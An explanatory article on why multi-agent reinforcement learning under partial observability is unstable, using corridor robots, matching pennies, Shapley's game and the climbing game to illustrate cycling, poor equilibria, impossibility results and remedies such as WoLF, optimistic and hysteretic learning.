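# Training instability in multi-agent reinforcement learning under partial observability

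## Background: several agents learning at once, each seeing part of the world

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. An agent is anything that observes, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward, such as a warehouse robot, a player in a video game or a trading program. Most of the underlying theory assumes a single learner in an environment whose rules don't change. That assumption fails with several learners, because each agent's environment includes the others, which are also changing. If each agent also sees only part of the environment, it often cannot tell that anything has changed, let alone what. Training may then cycle without settling, stop at a poor result, end differently on every attempt, or break down altogether.

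### One learner and fixed rules

Two delivery robots stand at opposite ends of a corridor too narrow for them to pass each other, and each has a parcel to deliver to the far end. For now, robot 2 runs a fixed program and only robot 1 learns.

The *state* is everything that affects what happens next, here the robots' positions and the parcels still to deliver. On each turn robot 1 picks an *action*, enter or wait, and receives a *reward* of +10 if it gets through, −10 if it gets stuck, or −1 if it waits. Its *policy* is its rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed, which may involve chance. The *value* of a state under a policy is the total reward the robot can expect from that state onward, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1.

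The standard model here is the Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule T(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state s′, and a reward rule R. Its defining feature is the Markov property:

Pr(sₜ₊₁, rₜ | sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, …, s₀, a₀) = Pr(sₜ₊₁, rₜ | sₜ, aₜ)

In words, once the robot knows the current state and its own action, the earlier history adds nothing to its forecast.

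Robot 1 does not know T or R at the start. One way to manage without them is Q-learning, which Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use as a running example. The robot keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a), the future reward it expects from taking action a in state s, and after every step it adjusts one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

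The bracket compares the old estimate with the reward just received plus the discounted estimate of the best continuation, where the maximum is over next actions a′. The learning rate α sets how far the entry moves. For a lone learner, the table converges to the true optimal values if two conditions hold. The robot must try every action in every state infinitely often, and α must shrink slowly enough that its successive values sum to infinity but fast enough that their squares have a finite sum. Setting α to 1/k on the kth try of an action in a given state meets the second condition.

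Both conditions concern the learner, but the guarantee also needs something from the world. The optimal values solve an equation built out of T and R. If the robot knew both rules and updated every entry exactly, each pass through the table would shrink the largest error at least by the factor γ, so with γ = 0.9 ten passes would remove about 65% of it or more. That works because every pass heads for the same point, and if T changes the point moves. Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*, accordingly call it the key assumption of the model that transition probabilities and reward distributions do not change over time. (Even a lone learner chases a moving target to some extent, since the estimate inside the bracket keeps changing. But its destination stays where it is.)

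### Four models

When both robots learn, the problem becomes a *Markov game*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 under the name stochastic game. A Markov game is a tuple ⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, {Rᵢ}⟩ with a set of agents I, a set of states S, a set of actions Aᵢ for each agent, a transition rule T(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ) and a reward rule Rᵢ for each agent. The next state and every agent's reward depend on the *joint action*, meaning all the agents' choices together. Every agent sees the full state. The game still has the Markov property as long as one conditions on the joint action, and most of the problems described below arise from that condition.

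A *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP) models a single agent that cannot observe the full state. The tuple is ⟨S, A, T, R, Ω, O⟩, where Ω is the set of possible observations and O(o | a, s′) is the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′. If robot 1's camera reaches only halfway down the corridor, "robot 2 is parked at the far end" and "robot 2 has just set off" produce the same image. A robot that acts on the image alone has to treat both cases alike, even if the right actions differ. It can do better with memory, using a policy that depends on the whole history of observations or on a *belief state*, which assigns a probability to each possible state given that history. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) is the usual reference and brought these techniques over from operations research.

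Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) extended the POMDP to teams in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*. Their *decentralised POMDP*, or Dec-POMDP, is a tuple ⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Ωᵢ}, O⟩. The whole team shares one reward function R, each agent has its own set of possible observations Ωᵢ, and O gives the probability of each combination of observations. Each agent must choose its actions using only its own observation history. Their motivating example was two robots pushing a box. Communicating takes time that the robots could spend pushing, so each robot needs a plan for what to do between messages. The model reduces to a POMDP when there is only one agent, but finding the best set of policies is provably much harder with two or more.

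In a *partially observable stochastic game*, ⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, {Rᵢ}, {Ωᵢ}, O⟩, each agent has its own reward rule. Albrecht and colleagues cite *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Hansen, Bernstein and Zilberstein, 2004) for this model. The corridor fits it if the robots belong to rival courier firms. The model reduces to a Dec-POMDP when the agents share a reward, to a Markov game when they see all states and actions, and to a POMDP when there is only one agent.

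### What one agent experiences

From robot 1's end of the corridor, robot 2 is part of the environment. Write π₂(a₂ | s) for the probability that robot 2 takes action a₂ in state s. The transitions robot 1 experiences are then the true ones averaged over what robot 2 might do:

T₁(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ π₂(a₂ | s) · T(s′ | s, a₁, a₂), summing over robot 2's actions a₂

With more partners, the product of their action probabilities takes the place of π₂.

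Suppose that when robot 1 enters the corridor, it gets through with probability 0.9 if robot 2 waits and 0.1 if robot 2 also enters. Early in training, robot 2 enters 20% of the time, so robot 1 gets through with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Robot 2 then learns that entering is rewarding and does so 70% of the time, which lowers robot 1's probability to 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. Robot 1's expected reward for entering falls from 0.74 × 10 − 0.26 × 10 = 4.8 to −3.2, even though the corridor and T have not changed. Waiting a turn gives a reward of −1, so robot 1's better immediate choice has changed from entering to waiting.

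MARL is *non-stationary* because an agent's expected return can change even when its own policy does not, as the other agents update theirs (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*). Single-agent convergence guarantees then no longer hold. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues point out that if the other agents stop learning and play fixed policies, even random ones, a fully observed environment is Markovian again and ordinary single-agent algorithms suffice.

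The harm done by a partner's update depends partly on how quickly the learner forgets old rewards. If each attempt at the corridor is a separate one-turn episode and α = 1/k, robot 1's estimate for entering is the average of all the rewards so far. After a hundred tries with the old partner, the estimate is near 4.8. After a hundred more with the new one, it is near 0.8, which is accurate for neither partner and still favours entering. The estimate needs about 264 tries with the new partner to drop below −1, and robot 2 is unlikely to keep the same policy for that long. A constant α of 0.1 would get there in about 13 tries, but it breaks the condition on learning rates, and the estimate would keep fluctuating with the random outcomes of the last few tries.

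Partial observability makes this worse because robot 2's action now depends on what it has seen, which robot 1 has not. *(A Partial Survey of) Decentralized, Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) describes the resulting problem as a POMDP whose hidden state includes the other agents' histories as well as the state of the environment. When robot 1 gets stuck, it cannot tell from its end of the corridor whether robot 2 changed its policy, robot 2 followed its old policy after seeing something unusual, or it was bad luck. A belief state does not solve this problem, because robot 1 would need to know robot 2's policy to work out what robot 2 has probably seen and done, and that policy is changing.

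### Who learns from what

In the simplest arrangement, *independent learning*, each agent runs a single-agent algorithm on its own observations, actions and rewards, and treats the other agents as part of the environment. All the problems in the corridor example apply to it. Amato says it is an open question which assumptions would make independent Q-learning converge, and what it would converge to.

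Independent learning often works anyway. Albrecht and colleagues trained two agents to collect two items on an 11-by-11 grid, one of which the agents had to collect together. They compared independent Q-learning with *central learning*, in which a single policy chooses everyone's actions. Across 50 training runs, the independent learners improved faster because each had only 6 actions to explore in a given state, while the central learner had 36 combinations. Both methods eventually learned the best joint policy, which takes 13 steps. However, the agents saw the whole grid and every episode started from the same position, which made the task easier for independent learners.

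Central learning uses one learner to choose actions for all the agents, so no agent has to learn alongside others whose policies are changing. However, the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. With 6 actions each, three agents have 216 joint actions and five have 7,776. Under partial observability, it may also be impossible to split the central policy among the agents, because each sees only its own surroundings. If every agent saw the full state, each could carry a copy of the policy and execute its own part.

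*Centralised training with decentralised execution* is the common compromise. Agents use shared information while they learn but only their own observations when they act. The shared information typically goes into a *critic*, a learned estimate of future reward that guides changes to the policies and isn't needed after training. In *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues (2019) write that each agent in one such method perceives the environment as stationary, since its critic takes in everyone's observations and actions. This is right about the transitions, because T never changes given the state and both robots' actions. It is less accurate about value, which also depends on how robot 2 will behave on later turns. Robot 2 is still learning, so a central critic removes much of the problem but not all of it.

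A shared reward also creates a *credit assignment* problem, because it is hard to tell which agent's actions caused the reward. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) gives an example in which two agents gather resources for a common score. One agent sees a resource and walks away from it just as the other picks one up elsewhere. The team scores +1, and the agent that walked away learns that walking away is good. Each agent must also work out which of its own earlier actions deserve credit, as in single-agent learning.

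### What "instability" can mean

Researchers use "instability" for at least four different failures, and a measurement that detects one can miss another. A useful reference point is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing only its own policy. Counting a single turn, "robot 1 enters, robot 2 waits" is a Nash equilibrium. Robot 1 expects 8 from entering and would get −1 by waiting, while robot 2 gets −1 from waiting and would expect −8 by entering.

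*Cycling* means that the policies keep changing and never settle. If both robots always enter, each would do better to wait, and once both wait, each would do better to enter. Robots that update at the same time can go back and forth indefinitely. Better engineering will not always fix this, since Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) proved in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* that failure to converge to Nash equilibria is a general limitation of any learning dynamics that meet a minimal set of conditions. Reward curves can hide cycling, because for some algorithms the average reward converges to its equilibrium value while the policies do not converge, so one has to plot the action probabilities during training to see it. Cycling is not always bad for the agents. Albrecht and colleagues report an analysis of an idealised independent Q-learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma,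 the standard game in which two players each gain by betraying the other. The learner could behave chaotically and still earn a higher average reward than it would at equilibrium.

*Convergence to a poor solution* looks like success on a plot because the curves flatten in both cases. In the game Stag Hunt, two hunters earn 4 each if both go after the stag and 2 each if both go after hares. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets 0 and the hare hunter gets 3. Against an untrained partner who picks at random, the stag is worth 2 on average and the hare 2.5, so both learners drift towards hares, and once there neither gains by switching alone. Testing for an equilibrium will not reveal the problem, because hunting hares together is an equilibrium. Comparing the agents' return with the best achievable return will. That best return can be calculated in small games, but in large ones it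 has to be estimated from the best result any method has reached.

*High variance between runs* means that the same algorithm with the same settings produces different results depending on the random seed, the number that determines all the chance events in a run. The remedy is to repeat the training many times and report the spread of final returns along with the mean. It matters whose returns one reports. If robot 1 ends up going first in half the runs and giving way in the other half, its average return is 3.5, which no single run produced, while the team's total is 7 every time. In November 2026, Maisonhaute and colleagues still listed high variance across implementations as one reason results in the field are hard to compare.

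In *numerical collapse*, value estimates or network weights grow without limit or become NaN (not a number), and performance drops suddenly and stays down. Engineers look for it in the size of the updates, the training error, and the magnitude of the critic's value estimates. The estimates can be checked against a hard limit. If no reward exceeds 10 in size and γ is 0.95, no true value can exceed 10 / (1 − 0.95) = 200, so a critic that estimates a state's value at 5,000 has diverged, even if the reward curve looks normal.

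*Poisoning* means deliberately corrupting rewards, observations or other agents' behaviour during training to damage the learned policy. A *deployment-time attack* interferes with agents after training, for instance by feeding a working robot false sensor readings.

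## Matching pennies: learners that circle and never settle

Matching pennies has two players, two actions and no hidden state, and simple learners still fail to settle in it. Each player secretly turns a coin to heads or tails, and then both reveal them. Player 1 wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Player 2's payoffs are the opposite, which makes the game *zero-sum*. Nothing in the game carries over from one round to the next, so any instability comes from the learning.

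In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose heads with probability 1/2. If player 1 favoured heads even slightly, player 2 would do best to play tails every time, and player 1 would then want to switch to tails. An equilibrium in which players randomise like this is called a *mixed* equilibrium.

### Why gradient learners go in circles

Let p and q be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 choose heads, and let x = p − 1/2 and y = q − 1/2 be their distances from one half. The coins match with probability 1/2 + 2xy, so player 1's expected payoff is 4xy and player 2's is −4xy.

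A gradient learner shifts its probability in whichever direction raises its expected payoff, at a speed proportional to the slope. For player 1 the slope is 4y, and for player 2 it is −4x. If both adjust continuously,

dx/dt = 4y and dy/dt = −4x

The squared distance from equilibrium, x² + y², changes at the rate 2x(4y) + 2y(−4x) = 0. The players therefore circle the equilibrium at a constant distance, completing a lap every π/2 units of time.

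Neither player needs to see the other's probabilities to learn this way. Player 1 earns an average of 2y per round from heads and −2y from tails, and the difference, 4y, is the slope it needs. It can estimate this difference from its own wins and losses, without any information that an opponent exists. To player 1, the game is like a pair of slot machines whose odds keep drifting.

Each shift is also sensible given what the player has seen. Suppose player 1 chooses heads 60% of the time and player 2 is at 50%. Player 2 wins 60% of the time when it shows tails and only 40% when it shows heads, so it moves towards tails. That makes tails the better choice for player 1, which drifts down from 60%, passes 50% and keeps going. Heads is then better for player 2, and the cycle continues. Each move raises the player's expected payoff against the opponent's current strategy, but it also changes the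 opponent's expected payoffs from heads and tails.

Real learners take steps of some finite size h. If both update at once, the rules become x ← x + 4hy and y ← y − 4hx, and multiplying out gives

new (x² + y²) = (1 + 16h²) × old (x² + y²)

so the radius grows by a factor of √(1 + 16h²) at each step. With h = 0.05 the factor is √1.04, or about 2% a step. A lap takes about 32 steps, over which the radius grows by 87%. Starting from 60% and 50%, player 2's probability of heads would go past 1 on step 86, and the algorithm has to hold it at 1. From then on the players go round a loop that touches all four edges of the square of possible policies.

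The drift is outward because each step follows a tangent to the circle and so ends outside it. Smaller steps only slow the drift. Halving h from 0.05 to 0.025 still leaves growth of about 37% a lap. *A Robust Framework for Analyzing Gradient-Based Dynamics in Bilinear Games* (2020) states more generally that, for a payoff of the form xy, simultaneous gradient play diverges at any fixed learning rate unless it starts exactly at equilibrium.

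Shrinking the steps over time limits the drift. If step k has size 0.05/k^(2/3), the radius grows by only about 7% in total, however long training lasts. But the players never stop circling, because the step sizes still add up to infinity.

### Average play and the policies in use

Over a full lap, x and y both average zero, so each player's average policy and average payoff equal their equilibrium values. *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games* (Singh, Kearns and Mansour, 2000) proves a similar result for every game with two players and two actions. The policies converge to a Nash equilibrium or, if they don't converge, each player's average payoff still approaches its payoff at some Nash equilibrium. The proof assumes that the players know the whole game and see each other's current probabilities, and that the steps are either infinitesimal or shrink on a schedule such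 as 1/k^(2/3).

They also worked out which games cycle. For each player, they added the payoffs when both choose their first action and when both choose their second, then subtracted the other two payoffs, which gives u for one player and u′ for the other. If u and u′ have opposite signs, one player wants to match and the other wants to differ, and their policies can move around an ellipse forever. In matching pennies, u = 4 and u′ = −4, and the ellipse is a circle. If the signs agree, the policies settle. The corridor robots have u = u′ = −16, so two gradient learners would end with one entering and the other waiting, unless they began with identical policies.

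Average payoffs are reassuring if the players only care about their total winnings during training, but they matter much less if someone deploys the latest policy. Suppose the circle has radius 0.4 and training stops when player 1 chooses heads 90% of the time. Player 1's average payoff so far is close to zero, but an opponent who notices the bias can play tails every time and win an average of 0.8 per round. The payoff also swings between +0.32 and −0.32 twice a lap during training at that radius.

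The obvious fix is to use the average policy, which in matching pennies means averaging one number. This is much harder with neural networks. One can save old copies of the network and pick one at random for each game, but this requires storing them all. Averaging the copies' weights doesn't generally produce a network that plays their average policy. Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *Training GANs with Optimism*, considered averaging weights prohibitive for this reason and looked for an update whose latest policy converges.

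### Updates that damp the cycle

*Convergence of Gradient Dynamics with a Variable Learning Rate* (Bowling and Veloso, 2001) keeps the gradient and changes only the learning rate. Under its "Win or Learn Fast" (WoLF) rule, a player learns slowly while winning and quickly while losing. A player is winning if its current policy earns more against the opponent's current policy than its equilibrium policy would.

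In matching pennies the equilibrium policy always earns zero, so player 1 is winning when x and y have the same sign and player 2 is winning when they differ. The winner is always moving away from one half, while the loser is moving back towards it. Slowing the winner therefore brings the players closer to equilibrium with each quarter-lap. If the slow rate is half the fast one, the distance from equilibrium is multiplied by √(1/2) each quarter-lap, which reduces it to a quarter over a full lap. If only one player follows the rule, the distance still halves each lap.

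Bowling and Veloso proved that with infinitesimal steps, policies and payoffs converge to a Nash equilibrium in every two-player, two-action game where both players use the rule. But the rule requires each player to know its own equilibrium policy, which depends on the other player's payoffs because it is the mix of actions that the other player cannot exploit. In *Multiagent learning using a variable learning rate* (2002), they tested a practical version that estimates the value of each action from the player's own rewards and compares the current policy with the player's average past policy, which stands in for the unknown equilibrium. In matching pennies, its swings got steadily smaller, while the same learner with a constant rate kept oscillating. They did not prove that the practical version converges, and the theorem does not extend to larger games.

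An *optimistic* update uses a forecast instead. The player assumes that the slope will change over the next step as it did over the last one. If gₜ is the slope at step t, then

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + h(2gₜ − gₜ₋₁)

and likewise for y. This works because an opponent that learns gradually is predictable over one step. With h = 0.05 in matching pennies, the radius soon shrinks by about 2% a step, almost exactly the rate at which plain gradient learning pushes it out. It roughly halves each lap.

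Daskalakis and colleagues proved that the latest policies converge under this update in unconstrained zero-sum games where the payoff is linear in each player's choice. They were studying generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces artificial data and another tries to tell it from real data. In a small test, the first network only had to learn the mean of a distribution, the point (3, 4). Plain gradient learning circled that point, while the optimistic version reached it. Momentum, a penalty on large gradients and extra training for the second network each narrowed the circle but did not remove it. The optimistic version also worked with slopes estimated from random samples, provided the batches were reasonably large. A player that learns from individual wins and losses has much noisier estimates.

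Optimistic play still converges only if the step size h is small enough. *Optimistic Gradient Descent Ascent in Zero-Sum and General-Sum Bilinear Games* (de Montbrun and Renault, 2022) characterises the step sizes that give convergence and identifies the fastest one. For matching pennies, ignoring the edges of the square, the limit is about 0.144 and convergence is fastest at 0.125. Above the limit, optimistic play spirals outwards like the plain version.

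*Extragradient* updates use a trial step instead of a forecast. Both players take the trial step, measure their slopes at the new point, go back, and take the real step using those slopes. With h = 0.05 the radius shrinks by about 1.9% a step, nearly the same damping as with the forecast. But each step needs two rounds of measurement, and the players have to take their trial steps together, which is easy inside one training program but unrealistic for rivals.

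### How far the problem extends

With two players and two actions each, the pair of policies is a point moving in a square, and it can only end up at rest or in something like a loop. More actions or more players allow chaos as well. They also remove the consolation about averages, as a game devised by Lloyd Shapley shows. Each cell gives the row player's payoff and then the column player's:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
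|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |
| Row 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| Row 3 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

The only equilibrium is for both players to choose all three actions equally often. But suppose they are at row 1, column 2. The row player gains by moving to row 3, then the column player gains by moving to column 1, and after four more moves they are back where they started. They never land on a cell that pays 0, 0, so together they collect 3 per round, more than the average of 2 they would collect at equilibrium.

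Shapley used the game to show that *fictitious play*, in which each player best-responds to the other's past frequencies, need not converge. Daskalakis, Frongillo and colleagues, in *On Learning Algorithms for Nash Equilibria*, showed that *multiplicative weights*, a standard algorithm that raises the probability of each action according to its payoff, can also fail to converge. Two players who start with the same policy and learn at the same moderate rate do reach equilibrium, but from almost any other start, even their average policies move away from it. Each player plays one action almost exclusively for a spell and then switches, and each spell is longer than the last by a roughly constant factor. If spells doubled in length, for example, each would make up about half of all play by the time it ended, so the average would never settle.

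In 2003 Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved that no *uncoupled* learning rule converges to Nash equilibrium in every game. A rule is uncoupled if a player's updates do not depend explicitly on the other players' payoffs. Independent learners fit this definition, since they usually cannot know the others' payoffs. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2020) point out in *No-Regret Learning and Mixed Nash Equilibria* that the theorem also covers *no-regret* learners. A player's regret is the difference between its total payoff and what the best fixed action would have given it over the same rounds, and a no-regret learner's average regret per round goes to zero.

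Flokas and colleagues then asked which equilibria such learners can reach if they start nearby. They studied *follow the regularised leader*, a family of algorithms that includes multiplicative weights and a form of gradient learning. These algorithms total what each action would have earned so far and favour the actions with high totals, while a penalty keeps the policy from becoming too extreme. They found that only *strict* equilibria, where every player has a single best action, are both stable and attracting, which rules out all mixed equilibria.

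The proof follows a cloud of slightly different starting points. An attracting equilibrium would have to shrink this cloud, but its volume stays constant in every game when measured in the learners' running totals instead of their policies. In matching pennies, for example, a patch of starting points rotates about the centre without shrinking. The theorem is for continuous time, and finite steps tend to make matters worse, as the 2% drift did. The theorem doesn't cover optimistic learners, because they add a forecast to the running totals.

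*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) drops the restriction to uncoupled rules. Its impossibility theorem covers any continuous rule that maps the players' current policies to their next ones, even a rule designed with full knowledge of the game. For some games, every such rule fails to reach the Nash equilibria from at least some starting points. The games in the proof are *degenerate*, meaning that they contain exact payoff ties that a tiny change would break. The paper also gives an impossibility result for *approximate* equilibria, where no player can gain more than a small amount ε by deviating. This result avoids the reasonable objection that exact ties hardly ever occur in practice, because the games for which every rule fails make up a positive share of all games. Based on numerical results, the paper puts the range of ε at zero to 0.09.

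For exact equilibria, though, the objection is correct. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) showed in *Nash-convergence of Game Dynamics and Complexity* that every nondegenerate game has a rule that converges from every starting point. Their simplest construction picks one of the game's equilibria and moves the players straight towards it, slowing down near any other equilibrium on the way. But whoever writes the rule must already know where that equilibrium is, and finding one is among the hardest problems in PPAD, a class of search problems that always have a solution but for which nobody has a polynomial-time method.

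So a convergent rule exists, but it may take too much computation to run. Biggar and colleagues proved that if the steps of their simplest construction could be computed in polynomial time, every problem in PPAD could be solved in polynomial time. For two broader families of rules, they derived other consequences that most complexity theorists consider unlikely. The general case is still a conjecture, and the usual style of proof is unlikely to settle it, because they showed that a polynomial number of queries to a convergent rule may reveal nothing useful about where the equilibria are. They suggest giving up Nash equilibrium as the standard prediction and instead describing a game by where its learning dynamics end up.

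### Adding states, and what remains possible

Even when no-regret learners don't reach a Nash equilibrium, their average joint play approaches the set of *coarse correlated equilibria*, which satisfy a weaker condition. In such an equilibrium, the players' recommended actions are drawn from a joint probability distribution, and no player would gain by ignoring the recommendations and committing to one fixed action beforehand. Efficient algorithms achieve this convergence in any one-state game, such as matching pennies. The guarantee can be weak, because some coarse correlated equilibria consist entirely of actions that are worse than an alternative whatever the other players do.

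Even this guarantee does not carry over to games with several states. A Markov game can be treated as a one-state game in which each complete policy is a single action, but the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. With 100 states and two actions there are 2¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, or about 10³⁰. Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023), in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games*, asked whether a better algorithm could give every player vanishing average regret when all of them run it independently. They required it to work only against copies of itself, not against hostile opponents.

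They proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can do this for two players whose policies depend only on the current state, assuming that the hardest PPAD problems have no polynomial-time solution. With three players, the result also holds for policies that use the whole history, under a slightly stronger assumption. The proof again relies on Nash equilibrium. Anyone with such an algorithm could encode an ordinary two-player game as a Markov game, run the algorithm on it, and convert the output into an approximate Nash equilibrium of the original game.

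The difficulty remains even if the designer knows the rules of the game and one central program computes all the policies, as long as the players then randomise independently. If the rules are unknown, the number of episodes needed grows exponentially with the number of players, and this result doesn't depend on any assumption about computational complexity. These results apply to games whose players see the full state. Partially observable stochastic games include those games as a special case, so a general algorithm for partially observable games would face at least the same difficulty.

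These theorems describe the worst case, but a particular game may be much easier. Convergence results exist for two-player zero-sum games, for two-player games in which one player has only two actions, and for *potential games*, where a single function rises whenever any player improves its own payoff, as happens when teammates share a reward. In zero-sum games with one state, the average policies of no-regret learners approach a Nash equilibrium even while the current policies circle. Potential games can still cause problems for gradient learners when choices are continuous, as with network weights. In *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games*, Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry (2020) identified a non-negligible subset of local Nash equilibria that gradient learners avoid in such games. At a local Nash equilibrium, no player gains by slightly changing its own choice.

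Foster and colleagues note that an existing algorithm achieves vanishing regret in Markov games under a weaker standard, which compares each player only with fixed policies that ignore history. They regard this standard as too weak in general, because the best reply to a changing opponent often depends on history.

Alternatively, the learners can coordinate a little. In *V-learning*, which Foster and colleagues also discuss, the agents train independently and only afterwards use shared random numbers to draw a joint policy from what they have learned. This policy is a coarse correlated equilibrium, even against deviations that depend on history. The hardness theorem does not apply because the shared random numbers let the agents correlate their choices. A company training its own fleet of robots can easily supply these numbers, but rival firms whose robots meet in a corridor would first have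 to agree on a source.

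## The climbing game: teammates that settle on a poor solution

The players in matching pennies circle because one player's win is the other's loss. Teammates who share every reward have no such conflict, and simple learners on a team usually do settle. But they may settle on a poor solution, as the learners in Stag Hunt did. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, showed this with a small example called the climbing game. Two players each choose one of three actions without seeing the other's choice, and both receive the payoff in the matching cell:

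| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Row 2 | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The highest reward is 11, which the players get when both choose action 1, and this pair of actions is a Nash equilibrium. Both choosing action 2 gives a reward of 7 and is also a Nash equilibrium, because if only one player switches, the reward is at most 6.

### How the players miss the 11

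At the start the players know none of the payoffs and choose more or less at random. Against a random partner, the row player's average payoffs are:

- action 1: (11 − 30 + 0) / 3 = −6.3
- action 2: (−30 + 7 + 6) / 3 = −5.7
- action 3: (0 + 0 + 5) / 3 = 1.7

The column player's averages are −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7. Both players therefore move towards action 3, where they earn 5.

The players don't stay at (3, 3). With the column player on action 3, the row player gets 6 from action 2 and only 5 from action 3, so it switches to action 2. The column player now gets 7 from action 2 and only 6 from action 3, so it switches too. Each switch raises the shared payoff, and at (2, 2) neither player can gain by switching alone. To get from 7 to 11, one of them would have to try action 1 while the other was still on action 2, which gives them −30.

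Exploring at random for longer wouldn't help. Suppose the column player chooses action 1 with probability q and splits the rest evenly between the other two. For the row player, action 1 is then worth 26q − 15 and action 3 is worth 2.5(1 − q). Action 1 is therefore better only if q is above about 0.61, but a partner that chooses uniformly at random has q = 1/3.

This effect is called *relative overgeneralisation*. *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games* (Wei and Luke, 2016) defines it as preferring a worse equilibrium to a better one because each player's action in the worse one does better against arbitrary partner actions. In the climbing game, it draws players towards action 3, which leads to the worse equilibrium two switches later. *Lenience towards Teammates Helps in Cooperative Multiagent Learning* (Panait, Sullivan and Luke, 2013) points out that the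 effect can shift the search from the best solution towards a robust one, which some problems call for. For example, a robot whose partner often malfunctions might be right to prefer action 3.

### Watching the partner barely helps

Claus and Boutilier compared two kinds of player. Independent learners kept one value estimate for each of their own actions. *Joint-action learners* also saw their partner's action after each round. They kept an estimate for every pair of actions and, as in fictitious play, used the frequencies of the partner's past actions to estimate the value of their own. Both kinds chose an action with probability proportional to e^(Q/T), where Q is the action's estimated value and T is a *temperature* that fell during training. A high temperature makes choices nearly random.

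In a warm-up game with a reward of 10 for matching and 0 otherwise, the joint-action learners did only slightly better over 100 trials. They had more information, but they still valued each action by averaging over the partner's likely behaviour. In the climbing game, a joint-action learner can have learned that the reward for (1, 1) is 11 and still value action 1 at −6.3 while its partner is choosing at random.

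Claus and Boutilier argued that both kinds of learner almost surely reach an equilibrium if the usual Q-learning conditions hold and exploration decays to zero. The theorem doesn't establish which equilibrium they reach, and reaching it can take a long time. Suppose a joint-action learner in the column seat has seen its partner play row 3 in n rounds before the partner moves to row 2. After m rounds of row 2, the learner's estimate is 7m / (n + m) for action 2 and (5n + 6m) / (n + m) for action 3. It switches to action 2 only once m exceeds 5n, so after 1,000 rounds at (3, 3) it needs more than 5,000 rounds of row 2 to switch. In early experiments, Claus and Boutilier found that basing beliefs on a limited stretch of history helped.

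### Noise from a partner's exploration

A partner's exploration can cause a separate problem, even after the players have found the 11. Suppose both have settled on action 1, but the column player still spends 10% of its rounds trying the other two actions equally often. The row player's average from action 1 is 0.9 × 11 − 0.05 × 30 = 8.4, while action 3 would average 0.25. Action 1 is still clearly best, and a row player with accurate averages would choose it. But a single −30 pulls the row player's estimate from 11 down to 6.9 with a learning rate of 0.1, and to −25.9 with a rate of 0.9. If the row player then gives up on action 1, the column player starts to see penalties as well.

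Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, call this the *alter-exploration* problem. It gets worse as teams grow. If each agent explores 10% of the time, at least one is exploring in 19% of rounds with two agents and 65% with ten. Smaller learning rates and less exploration reduce this noise, but they don't prevent relative overgeneralisation, because the wrong action has the higher true average reward against a random partner.

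### Remedies that discount bad rewards

An *optimistic* learner assumes that a bad reward was its partner's fault and that the partner will learn better. It therefore lets its estimates rise but never fall:

Q(s, a) ← max { Q(s, a), r + γ max Q(s′, a′) }

In the climbing game, this means each player remembers the highest payoff it has received from each action. The row player ends up with 11, 7 and 5 and the column player with 11, 7 and 6, so both choose action 1. If several pairs of actions tie for best, the players could choose actions from different pairs, so each keeps its current choice until another action has a higher remembered payoff. Lauer and Riedmiller, who proposed the method in 2000, proved that it finds the best joint policy when nothing in the environment is random.

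Optimistic learning fails when rewards are random. In one variant of the game, (2, 2) gives a reward of 14 or 0 with equal probability, which still averages 7. An optimistic learner keeps 14 as its estimate for action 2, so it rates action 2 above action 1 and cannot correct the mistake.

A *hysteretic* learner gives bad rewards less weight than good ones by using a smaller learning rate to lower an estimate than to raise it. Matignon and colleagues used 0.1 for raising and 0.01 for lowering. An estimate stops drifting when the upward and downward updates balance. Against a random partner in the original game, this happens at 6.7, 4.8 and 4.2 for the row player's three actions and at 6.7, 3.3 and 5.4 for the column player's, so both favour action 1.

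When rewards are random, this only softens the problem. If both players settle on action 2 when it pays 14 or 0, their estimates balance at 12.7, which is more than the 11 they would get by both choosing action 1. In the hardest variant, every cell is random, with the same averages as before. The row player's action 1 now yields 10, 12, 5, −65, 8 or −8, and its action 2 yields 5, −65, 14, 0, 12 or 0. The balance points become 7.0 and 8.3, so action 2 looks better even when the partner acts at random.

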